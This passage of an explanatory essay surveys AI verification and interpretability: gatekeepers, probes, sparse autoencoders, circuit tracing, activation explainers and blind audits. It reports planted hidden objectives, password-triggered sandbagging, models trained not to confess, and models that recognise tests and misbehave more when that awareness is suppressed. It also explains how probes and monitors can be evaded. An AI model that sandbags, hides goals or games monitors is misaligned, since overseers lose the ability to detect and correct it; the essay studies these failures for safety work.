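The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into testing these ideas in its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks the AI's outputs, as the braking program does.

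In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, from May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann explains why this changed. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own models to tools that any AI agent can use to write and check formal models and proofs. ARIA also came to think that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. The programme ends in late 2027.

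Cybersecurity now comes first, partly because verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers at DARPA, the US defence research agency, including on a manned helicopter. Ammann hopes to move on to power grids, transport and medical devices. For climate, epidemics and the economy, the thesis suggests that verifiers might have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct, which concedes much of Dickson's point about complex systems.

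The agency also hopes to use certificates that a neural network helps to find. In the car example, the certificate is the quantity d − v²/16, the distance left after an emergency stop. The car is safe as long as this quantity never falls below zero. Nobody can write down such a quantity by hand for a power grid, but a network could learn one and a checker could confirm that it works. Checking a learned certificate runs into the limits on verifying networks, although the certificate can be far smaller than the AI it certifies.

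### Checking an agent's plan

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases, are a natural use for a gatekeeper. Suppose an agent has to write its plan as a short program before it acts:

1. Read the customer list.
2. Write a summary of it.
3. Email the summary to a given address.

A company might require that nothing derived from its customer list be sent to an outside address. The checker labels the list and everything computed from it as private, and rejects an agent's plan if any step would send private data outside the company. The check doesn't depend on why the agent chose the address, or whether a malicious web page suggested it. The rule will cause some false alarms, because even a summary that gives only the number of customers is labeled private.

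The check is only as reliable as the checker's model of the tools. If the agent plans to save the summary to a folder that outsiders can read, but the model lists that folder as internal, the plan passes. A critic of Omohundro's position gave the harder example of a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Proving that an agent will do no harm is much harder than proving that it follows a stated rule, because the checker would need a model of every system the agent might contact, including bugs that nobody has found yet.

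Checks during use can catch some of these gaps. Ammann describes combining a main controller with a monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model predicts, and a backup controller that can take over. In the car, the monitor would measure how quickly the car slows when braking and switch to a more cautious model on a wet road. This helps only if the first sign of trouble comes early enough to act on. With an agent, the first sign may be an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

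The thesis also proposes planning tools for uses such as supply chains and transport, with recommendations that come with guarantees others can check. In May 2026 these tools were still a goal. The year's concrete results were in code and mathematics, where a checker can work from a complete set of rules.

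## What it takes to understand a model from the inside

Checking a model's outputs works only if someone can write down which outputs are acceptable. For requirements like "never give catastrophic advice", researchers also study how a model produces its outputs, hoping to predict what it will do on untested inputs. This research is called interpretability.

### Plausible, faithful and complete explanations

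Anyone can download the 8 billion weights of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, but reading them would reveal almost nothing about how it behaves. Understanding the model also requires an explanation of what the weights do. An explanation can be plausible without accurately describing what the model computes, and even an accurate one can be incomplete.

The two-ReLU network from the verification example is small enough to show the difference. It computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂.

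A plausible explanation sounds right and fits the examples people have seen, but it can still be false. In this network, h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₂. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give 1.6, and inputs of 0.5 and −0.2 give 1, so someone who had seen only these examples might wrongly conclude that the first layer discards x₂ and the network then doubles x₁.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the role an internal state plays in producing the output. In the two examples, a faithful explanation is that both units carry x₂, which cancels when the network adds them.

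Even that explanation is incomplete, because it leaves out what happens on other inputs. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, h₂ is 0, nothing cancels, and the output is 1 instead of 0. To support a worst-case claim, an explanation must be complete, meaning that it includes everything that could change the output on any input in the stated range.

Experts also produce plausible explanations that turn out to be false. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. One internal component seemed to represent "the sum ends in 5", judging by the texts in which it was active. Running all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 showed that it actually represents "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". It responds to 36 + 59 but not to 47 + 28, whose sum also ends in 5. The components involved in refusing a dangerous request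 can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of inputs to test, and the researchers expected their descriptions of those components to be less accurate.

### Reading information with a probe

The numbers that a layer outputs are its activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that tests whether a weighted sum of these numbers reveals some property, such as whether a text is in French:

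1. Run the model on texts whose language is known, and record the activation h for each one.
2. Fit weights w and a constant c so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + c)) is close to 1 for French texts and close to 0 for the rest.
3. Measure how often the probe is right on new texts.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, at least for texts like those in the test, but not that the model uses it. In the small network, (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals x₂ whenever both ReLUs are active, so a probe can read x₂ perfectly from the activations even though x₂ has no effect on the output in that region.

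Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in language models, such as sentence length and grammatical categories. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers should be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a model. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the model may store it in a form that no weighted sum can read.

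### Changing an activation

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the activation and watch the output. A common method is to add a multiple α of some direction v:

h → h + αv

With inputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the small network has h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 0.5. Raising h₁ by 0.2 and lowering h₂ by 0.2 changes the probe's reading of x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5, but the output stays at 1.6. Raising both by 0.2 leaves the probe's reading unchanged and raises the output to 2. This is because the output depends on the sum of the two units, not on the difference that the probe reads.

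Šekrst and Geld's main example of a good test is an Anthropic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a component for Texas and then answered "Austin". The experimenters suppressed that component and activated one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably not have produced California's capital if the component had not represented the state.

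A successful intervention shows that the model uses the information on the prompts tested, but other parts of the model may also affect the answer. An intervention that changes nothing can mislead too, because if two components do the same job, removing either one alone may have no effect.

Showing that only the parts named in an explanation matter takes a stricter test. Researchers would keep those parts, replace everything else with values the model computes on unrelated inputs, and check that the output stays the same. For a worst-case claim, the output would have to stay the same on every input the claim covers.

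### Splitting activations into features

The component for Texas wasn't a single unit. Many researchers think that language models represent more concepts than they have units, so each unit takes part in representing many concepts. They call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features. In its standard form, it computes

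f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Here f lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from the features. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly from the first two, with activities of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activity of 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction.

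A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names the feature. Researchers usually check the name by testing whether it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. Šekrst and Geld point out that this check can't distinguish what a feature does from something that merely tends to occur with it. Accurate reconstruction shows only that the features preserve the information in the activation, so researchers still need interventions to show that the model uses that information.

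The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a full list of what the model "truly" uses.

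*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the instability of features across runs matters less for ordinary behaviour than the 30% suggests. The features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Together, they still reflected structure that recurred from run to run, though each run divided it into features differently. These findings are less reassuring for worst-case reliability, because a feature that matters only on a rare trigger would also have little effect on average.

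### Tracing a circuit

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model. Ameisen and colleagues introduced circuit tracing, which describes how features lead to other features and finally to an output.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers that process the information at each token. The method replaces the processing layers with features and then traces the connections:

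1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the processing layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output y instead of copying its input, and each feature can contribute to every later layer. Training minimises the sum of ‖ŷ − y‖² over all layers, plus λ tanh(k‖dᵢ‖aᵢ) for each feature i. Here aᵢ is the feature's activity, dᵢ is its list of output weights and k is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an active feature costs at most λ.
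2. Choose a prompt and add error terms that correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong on it. Hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
3. Draw an attribution graph, in which the edge from feature s to feature t has strength a_s × w, where w is the weight connecting them. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If "Texas" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 2 to "say Austin", it contributes 6.
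4. Remove the nodes that matter least. This usually leaves about a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Change features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main kinds of path. One works out the last digit and the others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. The feature for "6 and 9" is a necessary step on the last-digit path, because no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before its threshold, such a feature receives u(a) + v(b), with one term for each number. Suppose the feature should respond only when the sum is 5, so that this total is positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

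[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets on the right must be positive, so the feature also wrongly responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

Interventions confirmed the two kinds of path but not every detail. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91.

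### How much the circuits leave out

In the closest test of whether anything besides the features mattered, the replacement ran without the error terms. With 10 million features, it predicted the same next token as the original model, a small 18-layer one, on 50% of prompts. The test was harder than average because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. But the replacement kept the original attention layers, so even a perfect score would have left those unexplained.

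The normalised reconstruction error, which is zero for a perfect copy, was about 11.5% for the small model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7%, even with 30 million features. These errors accumulate along a path. In a representative graph, features and prompt tokens accounted for 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. The rest passed through error terms, which are unexplained.

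On unusual prompts, nearly all of the model's computation can go unexplained. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. This is a serious problem for worst-case claims, because attackers often write unusual prompts. The unexplained part could also hide a trigger like the one in the hash example, even if the average error is low.

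The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain how those patterns form. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it had copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it had identified that option as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

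An explanation for one prompt may not carry over to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. A feature that looks like a general "say 'during'" feature covers only some of the contexts in which the model outputs that word.

The replacement may also reach the right output by a different route from the original. To measure this, the researchers made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are still informative, since their estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is enough to suggest which mechanisms to test, but far from enough to rule out all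 others.

### Describing a model's state in words

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before answering. This is the easiest account of a model to read, but it is an output, not a record of the model's activations. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the answer often stayed the same. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that written reasoning is also becoming a weaker source of assurance, because models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

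Other methods train a second language model to describe the first model's activations. *LatentQA* trains a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) develops this into a more general tool. The oracle receives a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, and the method inserts the activations at the placeholders. The training questions have known answers, such as the content of a hidden instruction.

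The question put to an oracle can itself prompt an invented answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. When they asked one about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Simple rewording of the questions could shift the oracles' scores by 10%.

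Their main method needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short English text z, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

This formula doesn't require z to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text preceding each activation, and penalised the verbaliser for straying from the style of those summaries.

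After training, the autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of one layer. Their explanations still contained many false statements, at a rate that stayed about the same throughout training. One explanation of a text about Korean history named a historical source that did not appear in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, so the researchers treat the explanations as hypotheses to check by other means.

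Interventions can test whether a model uses the information an explanation describes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the explanation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to make it about "mouse" instead, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended on "mouse" or "house" in roughly half of its attempts. This is evidence that the model used the information in the explanation.

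Reconstruction alone can't provide that evidence. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the claim about the decision can be false without lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing.

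Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show that someone reading the explanations will learn the truth. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "honest" and "deceptive" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The score is unchanged, but a reader learns the opposite of the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such private codes in their autoencoders, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction.

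Denamganaï then tested how much the explanations help a reader. A language model read an explanation and had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar accounts with one or two false details. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled explanations and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

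But the conversation can't settle every question. Denamganaï also gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran each question again without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of what the probe could detect. Activation oracles also fell short of the probe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) likewise distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. A description that doesn't mention a hidden motive is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

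## Whether looking inside finds failures that tests miss

An incomplete explanation of a model can still be useful if it reveals a failure that testing would miss. Christiano argued in his 2018 post that this is most likely for malign failures, in which a model competently pursues a goal nobody intended.

Christiano illustrated the idea with aliens who simulate human evolution to train a mathematician. They take some humans out of the simulation and give them alien mathematics problems. After a few generations of selection have removed everyone who refuses, the remaining humans solve whatever they are given. From the answers alone, the aliens might conclude that humans always do as they are told. If they could read minds, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. He called the example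 exotic and somewhat implausible, but expected something similar to happen in messier practical situations.

### Why malign behaviour might leave traces

The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. A malign failure uses the model's intelligence to do something bad.
2. Training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data.
3. The parts that would carry out a malign failure are therefore already active on the training data, where they produce good behaviour.
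4. People can therefore look for the failure by examining the model on its training data, without knowing what would trigger it.

In the story, the fear of death is at work on every ordinary day, long before anyone has a chance to escape.

Step 1 is true almost by definition, but a failure can be disastrous without requiring much intelligence. For example, a model might recite a memorised password in reply to one strange request, using a part of its network that rarely runs. Christiano would call this a benign failure, and he thought transparency was much less likely to find such failures.

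Rohin Shah objected to step 2 because he took it to assume that an AI would not generalise well beyond its training data. He wasn't confident of that, especially for a general intelligence. Christiano replied that he hadn't meant this. He said a model can act intelligently in a new situation, but the parts it uses there must have done something in training, because training selects only for good performance on the training data. Shah accepted this and said he had misread the post.

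The move from step 3 to step 4 is weaker. The parts of a model that are active in training may be general skills that serve good and bad goals equally well. A bookkeeper who embezzles uses arithmetic learned at school, but watching the lessons would not have revealed the theft. Only the bad goal, or the condition that switches the model to it, would look suspicious, and that could be a tiny part of the model. Christiano's answer was that the model must in some sense be testing for the condition during training. A model with the hash trigger does compute the hash of every training input, but the test always gives the same result, so researchers would have to notice an apparently useless calculation among billions of others.

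People inspecting a model would also have to understand what they saw. Shah thought transparency could add safety but not guarantee it, because nobody can be sure that the tools show every possible failure in a form people understand.

The argument also assumes that nobody is hiding the failure on purpose. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that in some kinds of model an attacker can plant behaviours that no efficient method can find, even with full access to the weights.

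### Blind audits

Nobody knows which ordinary models, if any, have hidden goals. Researchers therefore test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find the hidden objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the teams made productive use of interpretability tools. The audit shows that people with full access can find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much of their success came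 from interpretability and how much from reading the training data.

Šekrst and Geld describe a later audit of the same model that comes closer to doing so. An AI auditor using a natural language autoencoder found the root cause without access to the training data. They add that researchers could confirm the answer only because someone had planted the objective. Researchers auditing a production model would have no known answer to check against.

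The UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

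The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three normal models of sandbagging. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model. The probes did better, indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team couldn't tell which results to trust.

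In a further 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models on up to 16 examples from each test. A single correct example restored a sandbagger's full performance. Training exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but it sometimes improved normal models too, and the final score was only two out of five. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove sandbagging, even where it can't reliably detect which models are sandbagging. The game involved one blue team and a handful of models, so its scores are not estimates of how often such audits succeed.

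### Auditing at a larger scale

Human audits are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an AI and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or cheating on impossible programming tasks. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess.

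The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
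| Many different openings for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Steering towards honesty hurt the audit because the models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, which sent the auditor after false leads.

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confessing, the tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training had penalised confessions directly, the auditor did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than without them. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool of any kind added more than about two points.

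One behaviour suggests why the black-box tools did better. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the auditor find this. But when the auditor made two versions of the model write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with the other. Several of the internal tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't trigger the behaviour. Christiano argues for examining a model on its training data, and here a black-box tool recovered something like that data.

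Internal tools helped in some cases. The auditor detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, though two black-box tools reached 15. In other cases the auditor didn't use the evidence the tools gave it. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might do better. But narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so hidden behaviours that develop naturally may be harder to find.

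In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. Their pipeline found thousands of such behaviours, mostly in real users' conversations, and measured which edits to the prompt changed them.

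Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions, and neither did replacing Opus with two other companies' models or letting an AI agent tune the prompts overnight. The tools sometimes revealed useful facts and were sometimes misleading. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described the causal link between them in only 0.6% of cases.

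These behaviours were visible in the conversation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the tools can find hidden ones. Karvonen and colleagues also ruled out changing the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment instead of predicting it. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations, but little evidence about changing them.

The tools are also improving. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the explanations reveal that a hint misled the model or that the model silently made something up. Denamganaï had found that they did not reveal when a hint misled the model. Using activations from several layers and positions improved the results, but longer training eventually lowered some of the auditing scores.

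### Detecting harmful requests

An auditor doesn't know what to look for. A developer who wants to detect harmful requests does, and can train a probe on examples.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared such probes with sparse autoencoders. They expected the autoencoders to cope better with new kinds of input, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts for the model Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the harmful test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. Some harmless ones only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

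The measure was the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ordinary linear probes reached 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single feature from an autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. A linear probe's score on the new prompts also fell by about 0.05 when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

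The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped expose a flaw in the data, and fixing it helped the linear probe too. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks. The researchers noticed the flaw because an autoencoder feature for question marks separated the two groups so well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws.

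Smith and colleagues afterwards gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not call the autoencoders useless. They could not say whether the autoencoders were at fault or whether "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts.

Later work put probes into a commercial product and showed how far they fall short of 0.999 in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Suppose a probe gives 10 words of a 10,000-word prompt a score of 8 and all the others −1. The harmful passage barely changes the average, which is about −0.99, but taking the highest score instead gives 8.

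Google's language models did about as well as the best probes on the same prompts, but cost over 10,000 times as much to run. The cheapest system that performed well used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the rest, fewer than 10%, to a language model. It missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. The probes' main advantage in this study was therefore their lower cost, not an ability to find harm that a careful reader of the text would miss. They also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence, and those are the attackers who matter for worst-case reliability.

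*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on an independent set of prompts, probes for harmful requests also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. The probes were partly reacting to alarming words. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not carry over to another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that harmful and harmless requests are especially hard to tell apart in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things.

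### What system cards report

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, includes a long section on the model's internals. Much of it concerns the possibility that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, a problem that behavioural tests have trouble with.

Anthropic wrote a series of emails to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, and some of the model's features responded to the emails' artificial or test-like nature, according to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of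 tests had grown stronger during training and influenced its behaviour even when it didn't mention being tested.

This is the best example so far of an internal method finding something that tests miss in a widely used model. A transcript can't show awareness that the model never puts into words, and the intervention suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look somewhat better than it was. The size of the effect is uncertain because suppressing features can disturb a model in other ways.

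The problem persisted in later models. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, according to the system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The model had often said that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic assumed that it recognised the others without saying so. Sayhan Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic again searched the activations for unspoken awareness of tests, this time in Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and studied the effects of suppressing that awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

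Outsiders can't easily tell how much a release decision depended on such findings. The discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* found that 26 of the card's 65 pages on alignment covered internal evidence. But when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, it based its public claim that misaligned behaviour was low on an automated assessment of what the models did. Interpretability seems to have served mainly as a check on behavioural tests, which provided most of the public justification for release.

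### Amodei and Nanda

Amodei hopes interpretability will go much further and become an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. In 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

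He argued that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, the company had found at most 3% of the concepts in the mid-sized model.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote its study of harmful intent, took the opposite view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He agreed that a deceptive model's internal workings should be harder to fake than its answers. But he thought people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard than testing. Interpretability tools make errors too, and failing to find a mechanism for deception doesn't prove that none exists. Even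 if researchers understood 99% of a model, the mechanism could be in the remaining 1%.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they covered. Nanda added that something harmful could be hidden in features that people believed they understood, for example in their exact values.

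Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Nanda wrote his post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then added a correction saying that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this. Both want to use interpretability alongside other methods, but they disagree about how reliable it can become. Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and he doubted that human researchers would reach it with any method for AI far more capable than people. He made an exception for breakthroughs by AI systems doing research, whose effects he felt unable to predict.

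They also look for different evidence. Amodei treats success in blind audits as a step towards the scan he wants. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda asks for measurable tasks on today's models that connect to a concrete safety goal. His team's comparison with linear probes and Anthropic's work on test awareness were both tasks of this kind. He noted that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's work.

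The 2026 results support Nanda's view on reliability. Even on the models where internal tools helped most, the AI auditor missed more than half of the hidden behaviours on average. Amodei's forecast could still come true, since its deadline falls between 2030 and 2035, but Anthropic's goal for 2027 would require very rapid progress.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the black-box tools' lead might not last. Asking a model about its hidden behaviour works well on research models, the commenter argued, because their makers have put little effort into shaping what the models say. Companies train commercial models much harder to appear friendly, which could make their answers less revealing without making their internals less informative. *AuditBench* supports this only partly, because stronger training against confessing weakened the internal tools as well as the black-box ones.

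### Training against the tools

When a tool reveals a failure, developers will be tempted to train the model until the tool stops finding it. Christiano warned that many rounds of this might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a hidden goal, and a tool detects 90 of them with no false alarms. Discarding those 90 leaves 10 bad models among 910, which cuts the risk of choosing a bad one at random from 10% to 1.1%. The tool finds nothing wrong with any of the remaining models, so running it again would not help identify the 10 bad ones.

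Training is riskier than throwing models away, because it can teach a model to pass. Suppose a developer adds a penalty for whatever a deception probe detects:

training loss = task loss + λ × p(h)

Here p(h) is the probe's estimate that the activation h shows deception, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A linear probe's output depends only on the weighted sum w·h. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by removing the deception or by moving the information about it into directions that don't affect this sum, and the developer can't tell which happened from the penalty alone.

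*AuditBench* shows that models can be trained to confess to hidden behaviours far less often while keeping those behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated attacker to extract confessions, then trained the models not to give them. This doesn't show that ordinary safety training would do the same, because the researchers deliberately included examples to preserve the behaviours.

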